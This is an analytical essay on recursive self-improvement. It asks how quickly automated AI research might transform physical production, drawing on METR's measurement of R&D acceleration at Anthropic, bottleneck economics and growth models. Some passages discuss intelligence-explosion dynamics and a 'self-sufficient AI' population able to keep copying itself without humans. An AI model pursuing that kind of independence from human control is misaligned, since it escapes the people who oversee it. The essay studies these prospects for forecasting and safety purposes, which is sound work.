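# Recursive self-improvement and the physical economy: how soon automated research could reach physical work

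## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could also outdo them at designing machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". AI research now partly works this way. At the AI company Anthropic, capabilities have been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, according to an outside assessment discussed in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

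That acceleration has happened almost entirely inside computers. If AI research becomes largely automatic, how many years will pass before physical production changes at a comparable pace? Published answers range from about a year to many decades. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about robots and factories, but much of it arises because people use the same words for different periods of time.

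*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several kinds of self-improvement: a model revising its own answer, a model training on data it generated, an agent rewriting its own code, and a system carrying out AI research by itself. The last of these, automated research, matters most for the physical economy because it could in principle be applied to robots and factories as well as software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes chip designs, manufacturing processes and robot bodies among the things such a system might improve. Even with a better chip design, a factory still has to make the chip.

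Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a sudden jump in capability. The question about physical production is conditional, so a sceptic can still ask what would happen next, and when, if the research did become automatic.

### Digital tasks, physical tasks and bottlenecks

A digital task is one a worker can do entirely through a computer. A physical task requires moving, growing, reshaping or measuring something in the world. Many jobs mix the two. A chip engineer, for example, lays out a circuit on a screen, waits weeks for a factory to produce a test wafer, then studies the measurements on a screen.

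Bottlenecks appear in mixed work. A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose scarcity limits the pace of the work, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Suppose a project takes ten months, five of thinking and five of waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes a hundred times faster, the project still takes a little over five months. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go.

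Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that once AI was writing most of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck. They extend the point to the economy, writing that recursive improvement alone does not imply an immediate change in industrial production. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, similarly argue that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed must wait for experiments, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing arbitrarily. Employees of leading AI companies have little reason to play down what their products can do, so their agreement that physical processes would cause a delay carries some weight. Neither group says how long the delay would be.

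The physical economy supplies AI research as well as using its results, so physical constraints can also slow the research. Favaro and Clark list chip fabrication and the expansion of the electricity grid among the things that might limit AI progress.

### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill examine that connection in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They divide AI progress into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and everything else about AI except its hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over research and design at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print the circuits. In the chip production loop,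 AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

Every loop has a delay before its next round can begin. In the software loop, the delay is the training run, which takes about three months for a new leading model by the essay's estimate, although improvements made after training arrive faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips. So the software delay could grow to two or three times the essay's figure, but probably not to ten times.

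Chip technology adds a manufacturing step. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design right away, but making enough chips then takes many months. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer to have an effect because someone has to build and install the new machines first.

Chip production needs new factories, called fabs. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up (quoted by SemiWiki). On the same call, he said construction of the company's second Arizona fab was complete but put volume production in the second half of 2027, more than a year later (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

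These are delays per round. In four years a three-month loop can go round sixteen times, and a four-year loop once.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Many months | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
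| Chip production | All labour that builds and runs chip factories | Years | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

The figures in the table come from the essay, which calls the last two columns very rough. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The chances of acceleration depend on whether doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output. If it does, each doubling comes sooner than the one before; otherwise, progress jumps when the loop becomes automatic and then slows again. The slowest loop is the most likely to meet this condition, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design then raises output further. The estimates leave out regulation and conflict.

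A software intelligence explosion happens when the software loop accelerates by itself, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also describe an explosion that needs better chip technology as well, and a "full-stack" one that needs all three loops. They expect AI to shorten the longer delays as it improves. In one of their scenarios, a large software explosion lasting months improves technology so much that the chip loops start out fast. In another, software gains level off after a factor of about a thousand, and the chip loops start slowly. Estimating the physical delay from today's construction times means assuming something closer to the slow start.

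### Why physical automation would come later and run slower

The broader term, which covers other industries as well as chips, is industrial explosion: accelerating growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse used the phrase in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), which Davidson and Hadshar present as a rough research note, developed the idea. Davidson and Hadshar picture a set of factories whose machines can together make every machine in the set, rather than a humanoid robot assembling a copy of itself.

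Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons why physical automation would start after the automation of AI research. Physical work covers a much wider range of tasks. It also produces less data. Office work generates documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, whereas recording how people handle tools and materials is expensive. Finally, physical work involves practical problems that digital tasks avoid, such as parts that jam and loads of gravel that differ from one another.

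The shortage of data matters less if future systems need less of it. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that systems produced by automated research could learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems require. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, because remote jobs taken together already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He points out that people have used remote manipulators on radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control.

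Those cases are good evidence that machines under competent control can do skilled work. They are weaker evidence that AI could provide that control, since human operators have a lifetime of motor skill. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* takes the opposing view, that progress in robotics is not just an intelligence problem, and criticizes most accounts of an intelligence explosion for never specifying what would have to be solved.

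Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years, and that algorithmic efficiency doubles in a year or less. For robot technology, they guess a doubling time of one to four years. That range includes the figure for chips, so the argument from speed is not strong by itself.

Their point about copying is harder to answer. Once a company has trained a powerful model, it can run millions of copies in parallel, but factories would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots even after engineers had perfected the design. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the same contrast. A complex factory also takes longer to build than a model takes to train. A better robot controller does not remove either delay, although better engineering might shorten both.

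Before robots are ready, AI systems could noticeably raise physical output by directing the people who do physical labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to come first because it needs only cognitive advances.

### Three intervals that share one name

"The delay" between automated research and a changed physical economy can mean three different quantities.

The capability interval is the time from automated AI research to machines that can do physical work in general. It ends once such machines exist, even if there are only a few. It could be very short if Binder is right about remote jobs, or long if robotics has hard problems of its own.

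Another is the build-up, the time from the first capable machines to the first doubling of physical output. During this period the machines work, but they and the machine tools needed to make more of them are scarce. In Binder's model, total output would take several years to double even if the necessary AI arrived today. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

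The third number is the doubling time after the build-up, when most of the economy consists of machines making machines. Binder puts it at roughly a year. It is the most quotable of the three numbers and the easiest to misread, because it excludes the slower build-up.

The readings can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose the capability interval is two years, the build-up is four years, and the later doubling time is one year. Output will then have doubled six years after the start, quadrupled after seven and grown eightfold after eight. One person could honestly describe this as a two-year delay, another as a six-year delay, and a third as an economy that doubles every year.

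The significance of a doubling also depends on what is doubling. Robots are a tiny part of today's economy, so their number can double several times while total output barely grows. Binder counts physical output rather than gross domestic product, arguing that an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices used to convert output into money. An economy might make eight times as much steel and machinery while its measured value rose by far less.

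### Where the clock starts and stops

The capability interval needs a starting event, and "automated AI research" is too vague to serve as one. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that changing the definition can double or triple the forecast for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She proposes three thresholds, each based on a thought experiment about what would happen to a sector's output if either the people or the machines were removed.

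A sector reaches adequacy when its output would no longer fall to zero without people, even if the machines ran at a tiny fraction of the former pace. No major sector has ever reached this point. Without farm workers, for example, tractors and combine harvesters would stand still and everyone would starve.

AI reaches parity in a sector when removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people would. People may still be better at many of the subtasks, but their labour as a whole contributes less than the AI systems do. AI reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. This is already true of chess if the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar, because adding a human partner to a computer only adds cost.

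The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent, because people and machines depend on each other. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without machinery, and by 100 percent without people. So machines can be indispensable to a sector without being adequate.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research, which is the work of improving AI systems, and to AI production, which is the physical chain that makes and runs them. That chain includes chips, fabs, power plants and the makers of fab equipment. Research adequacy would mean that a company's AI systems could still make some progress without its research staff. Production adequacy is a much stronger condition, because chips would have to keep leaving the factories with nobody working anywhere along the chain. If even one step still needed people, perhaps quartz mining, the whole chain would stop once stocks ran out,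 unless the machines found a substitute.

Other definitions fall between these thresholds. Cotra earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which dismissing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent. She places this somewhat beyond parity. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is also close to parity, though it compares AI with a stronger human team, and it does not imply that people have become a burden.

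In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a further milestone near the far end of the process, self-sufficient AI. This is a population of AI systems, together with its chips, power supply and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Skill alone is not enough, because if people still build and maintain the power plants, even very capable systems might fail to deploy enough robots in time. Production supremacy lies well beyond this point, and in her view people would then have nothing useful to add to any physical goal whose result an observer could check.

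Two forecasters could agree on the date of every one of these events and still report very different delays. The delay is longest when measured from research adequacy to production supremacy, and much shorter from research supremacy to production adequacy.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some estimates of physical growth are yearly rates and others are doubling times. For a quantity that grows by a fraction r each year, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where ln is the natural logarithm. An economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years.

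Theoretical models often use a continuous rate g instead, which compounds at every moment rather than once a year. The doubling time is then 0.693/g, so a quantity growing at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year doubles in 1.16 years, or about 14 months. Because of compounding within the year, this rate produces annual growth of 82 percent. At annual growth of 60 percent, doubling would take nearly 18 months.

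The same arithmetic helps define "a comparable pace". Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Physical output that doubled every 14 months would grow far more slowly than that, but about twenty times faster than an economy growing at 3 percent.

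## Measurements of AI speeding up its own research

Any estimate of the delay before physical work changes needs a starting date, and the evidence for one comes from inside the companies that build leading AI models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most of what the public knows about the technology has come from those companies. Much of this information consists of counts of activity. For example, in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

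Patel (2026) cites two more such figures in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay forecasting superintelligence by 2030. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top tenth of AI users used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

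These figures show heavy use of AI, but not how much sooner the next model arrives because of it. A company could hand most of its coding to AI and progress no faster if coding was not what limited its pace.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic's internal data. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team neither requested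 nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, roughly those with a clear right answer. METR called it highly uncertain and said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

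The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year now brings roughly as much improvement as two years used to. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

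METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

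Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence on whether the acceleration can continue. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could speed up other developers. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

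Anthropic's own estimate was not far from METR's. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

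### Other explanations for the faster trend

An acceleration alone does not show what caused it, and this one has a precedent. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain much of the change. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (in effect, trial and error with rewards) to work through a problem before answering, appeared at about the same time.

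In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration occurred mainly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Anthropic may therefore have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later and got the same one-time increase. This explanation conflicts with METR's attribution to AI, but the reasons for that attribution are redacted, and the public data are compatible with both explanations.

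Analysts also disagree about how much of the speedup was a one-time jump. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with progress otherwise keeping its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and that adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. After redrawing METR's graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. If so, some of the gain came from a single jump that need not recur, and the lasting acceleration is smaller.

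Even the lower figures exceed what some specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### From doubled progress to faster researchers

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She estimates that Anthropic's researchers would have to work roughly ten times faster for the company's overall progress to double.

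Progress in capabilities comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, any speed-up in overall progress has to come from software. If the two used to contribute equally, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

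Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that output varies with the square root of each, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas. If experiment compute stays fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises the labour estimate because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. She puts today's requirement at perhaps ten times the labour.

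She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but the agreement is weak support. In its 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Cotra's extrapolation also assumes that the acceleration compounds. Better models make researchers faster, and those researchers produce the next models sooner. She writes that if this continues, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI's help has to grow faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

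The public evidence does not show this happening. METR's main estimate compares an earlier rate of growth with a later one, so it can show that growth sped up once but not that it keeps speeding up. Cotra could answer that even a steady doubled pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing because, as she argues, ideas get used up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But one year of data, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, is weak evidence for an exponential forecast.

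### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later stage of training, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was willing to help competitors see where the company stood because he wanted developers to share a measure for safety standards.

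The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Pretraining loss does not capture gains made after pretraining, so this result does not show that research is going seven times faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's o3 and its earlier GPT-4o had about the same pretraining loss but scored 149 and 127 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's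 own loss curve. Capability indices show no matching break in trend for OpenAI. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which would weaken the link between loss and capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that most of the sudden fall is delayed human work. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived near the break as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The company could then also use computing power that had built up in the meantime. The timing fits, but gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not an established one.

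### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips come from factories, so computing power for experiments is the first physical limit on the software loop. How much it slows the loop depends on how well extra thinking can make up for running fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They describe the growth of algorithm quality A by the equation

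dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here K is research compute, L is the labour of human or AI researchers, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ determines whether proportional improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve; they get harder if φ is below 1. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at once. F combines compute and labour, and its key property is the elasticity of substitution between them, σ.

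If σ is above 1, abundant AI labour can largely replace scarce compute, and an explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. They find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

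The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, which implies that the two are substitutes. The estimate is 2.58, meaning that a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58 percent rise in compute per researcher.

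But the experiments were also getting bigger. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need a certain number of experiments near the size of the leading models. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replace total research compute with that number. They calculate it as research compute divided by the compute for training the company's models, multiplied by a factor for how far results from small experiments carry over to large ones. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than compute became cheaper. Companies nevertheless devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as they would if they could not replace them with labor.

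| Version of the model | What labour is combined with | Estimated σ | Software explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All research compute | 2.58 | Possible |
| Frontier experiments | Number of experiments near the size of leading models | −0.10 | Implausible |

The second estimate of the elasticity is negative, which makes no sense in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

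The baseline version uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the baseline were the right description. Both versions rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The weakest input is research compute, for which the authors had one reported figure, from OpenAI in 2024. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

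Better records would do much to settle the matter. The most useful would be each company's actual research compute by year, with headcounts that separate researchers from other staff. Controlled comparisons of small and large experiments would show how far results from one scale apply at the other. Data from after 2024 would be especially useful because AI has since added a great deal of research labour, while the estimates assume that it had added none.

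METR's finding also bears on this. If progress at Anthropic doubled mainly because AI added labour, and compute did not grow faster, then labour and experiments can hardly be perfect complements. That would not prove the baseline right, since AI may also have helped researchers learn more from each experiment. Cotra's tenfold figure also assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between the two estimates. If the elasticity were lower, doubling progress would take a larger speed-up in labour, and if it were low enough, no speed-up would be enough.

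### More researchers, harder ideas

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, doubling the number of researchers by copying them would not double a company's rate of progress, because copies duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for the results of others. Growth models represent this with an exponent, λ, on the number of researchers. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast. Cotra allows for this when she describes her tenfold speed-up as ten days of work for each calendar day, since a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person.

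Copying also fails when the copies are not good enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that standard models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher, as if enough first-year students could replace the person who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He distinguishes two ways AI progress feeds back into research. It can raise capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, or efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

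An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return, which is the number of times the relevant quantity doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

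For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 50 percent success. This has doubled every four to seven months. The resulting return is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22). The return for efficiency is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52), so the central estimate is barely above the threshold. In simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurred 49 percent of the time, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of cases. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and learning that rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

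It is easy to read too much into the 49 percent, because in Tadepalli's model computing power only runs AI researchers, and he deliberately leaves out the compute their experiments would use. If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, an explosion could fail to happen even where both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

These estimates also help assess two more general objections. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye* (2014) that making a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If the difficulty rises steeply enough, each generation of AI takes longer to produce its successor, and progress slows by itself. One reply is that more efficient software also lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which can offset some of the growing difficulty. Tadepalli's efficiency return measures whether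 this offset is large enough. The estimate is 1.07, but its interval reaches well below 1, so Naam could still be right.

Lambert objects that self-improvement is lossy, meaning that part of the gain disappears in each cycle. A lossy process can still accelerate if the return stays above 1, but the public data from Anthropic fit Lambert's view at least as well as they fit Cotra's extrapolation. The data show a large increase in pace, with no sign so far of a further increase.

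### The starting date and physical work

METR's figures give a rough check on whether Anthropic had reached Cotra's parity milestone, the point at which losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people. Suppose Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, progress would fall to about 1.2 times the old rate, a loss of 40 percent, or somewhat more if the remaining ideas have become harder to find. Removing the researchers would probably slow progress more than that, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. So Anthropic had probably not reached parity by October 2026, and full automation of AI research, which some estimates take as their starting point, would come later than parity.

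All of this evidence comes from work on computers. The capability index covers tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how well it reflects broader real-world ability. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, which in OpenAI's case was OpenAI's own code. Neither covers physical work, such as handling an unfamiliar part or waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory. If AI research at Anthropic really is moving twice as fast, robot software might improve sooner, but none of these studies measured whether it did.

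## Growth theory: when the part not yet automated sets the pace

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 of thinking and 20 of physical work. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, that part takes less than a day and the project takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the thinking alone can't make the project more than five times faster. At that point, halving the physical work would save ten days, while another hundredfold speedup in thinking would save about 19 hours.

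The example uses fixed proportions, so every project needs the same amounts of thinking and physical work. Even the factor of five assumes that the laboratory or workshop used to stand idle while people thought, and so has time for more projects. A factory that already runs around the clock gains nothing from faster planning unless the plans also get better. A chemist with more time to think, for example, may choose better experiments and run fewer of them. How far better thinking can replace physical work depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate for AI research.

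### How far thinking can replace physical work

Let C be the amount of cognitive work and P the amount of physical work. The standard formula for output Y is

Y = [a · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) · P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a is the weight on cognitive work. Take equal weights, and set both inputs to 1 at the start, so that output is also 1. With σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/P). As C grows without limit, the first fraction vanishes and output approaches 2. Unlimited thinking only doubles it. With σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of C times P, so a hundredfold increase in thinking gives ten times the output and there is no ceiling.

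The ceiling rises steeply between those two values. It is 1.35 at an elasticity of 0.3, 8 at 0.75 and 512 at 0.9. Two economists who agree about everything AI can do could still disagree about its effect by a factor of several hundred if they assume different elasticities.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same logic to the whole US economy. About two thirds of national income goes to labour, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work. If machines did all of that cognitive work infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level at 0.75. They prefer 0.3. The studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks has to be lower than that between capital and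 labour.

Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income paid to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. Falling prices outweighed the growth in quantity, as one would expect if computing is a poor substitute for everything else. But those computers could not do most cognitive work, let alone direct a robot, so the old elasticity may be a poor guide to AI. The calculation also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle, which matters a great deal.

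### Two routes to explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 percent in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. Growth models produce it when labour is no longer the fixed input, when research speeds up further research, or both.

Start with labour. Machines need people to run them, and nobody can manufacture people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider what happens once capital can replace labour completely:

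Y = A · K + B · L

Here K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are their productivities. A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 1, owners reinvest half of what the machines make, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows 40 percent a year with no new technology. If A also rises, the growth rate rises too. Natural resources would replace labour as the scarce input, but they earn less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek calculate that growth could still settle at more than ten times its present rate.

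If physical tasks stay manual, this route fails at the start, because machines cannot build more machines without people, and extra machines sit idle without workers to run them. Unlimited cognitive work would raise output once, to a limit set by the elasticity of substitution. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at manual work.

Trammell and Korinek point out, though, that capital can multiply quickly as long as machines replace people in making capital goods. Nursing and cooking could stay manual and hold back consumption without slowing the growth of steel mills.

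The cost of robots seems a smaller obstacle than their ability. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware able to match one worker's brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth in their model passes 30 percent a year if the economy saves a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. The $15,000 does not include a robot body. By the same formula, adding a $30,000 robot for each worker, the price Binder uses in an example, raises the required saving rate to about 43 percent. That is very high, but it does not rule out growth that fast.

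The research route starts from the fact that more output can pay for more research, which raises productivity and therefore output. Ideas also get harder to find, so the loop speeds up only if extra research pays off quickly enough. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the condition in a 2019 paper, and Trammell and Korinek restate it in a few lines. Let output be Y = A · K^α, where α is the weight of capital in production. If capital keeps pace with output, K grows in line with A^(1/(1−α)). If machines also do the research, the growth rate of A is proportional to K^λ · A^(−β), where λ measures the return to extra research and β how fast ideas get harder to find. Combining the two makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ/(1−α) − β). Growth accelerates without limit when that exponent is positive, which is the same as

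α + λ/β > 1

In a widely used estimate, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put λ/β at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so α has to exceed 0.68. Capital's share of income in US private business was 0.42 in 2023, so machines would have to take over much more of production than they have so far, but not all of it.

Manual work can break this loop in two places. If much of production still needs people, α stays low. If experiments still need human hands, machines supply only part of the research effort, so the relevant λ shrinks. If people still did half the research, by weight, α would have to reach 0.84.

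The algebra also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which holds α constant. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share of income shrinks as machines become plentiful, as happened with computers, and the condition eventually fails unless machines keep taking over new tasks. With a low elasticity, almost complete automation therefore has very different effects from complete automation.

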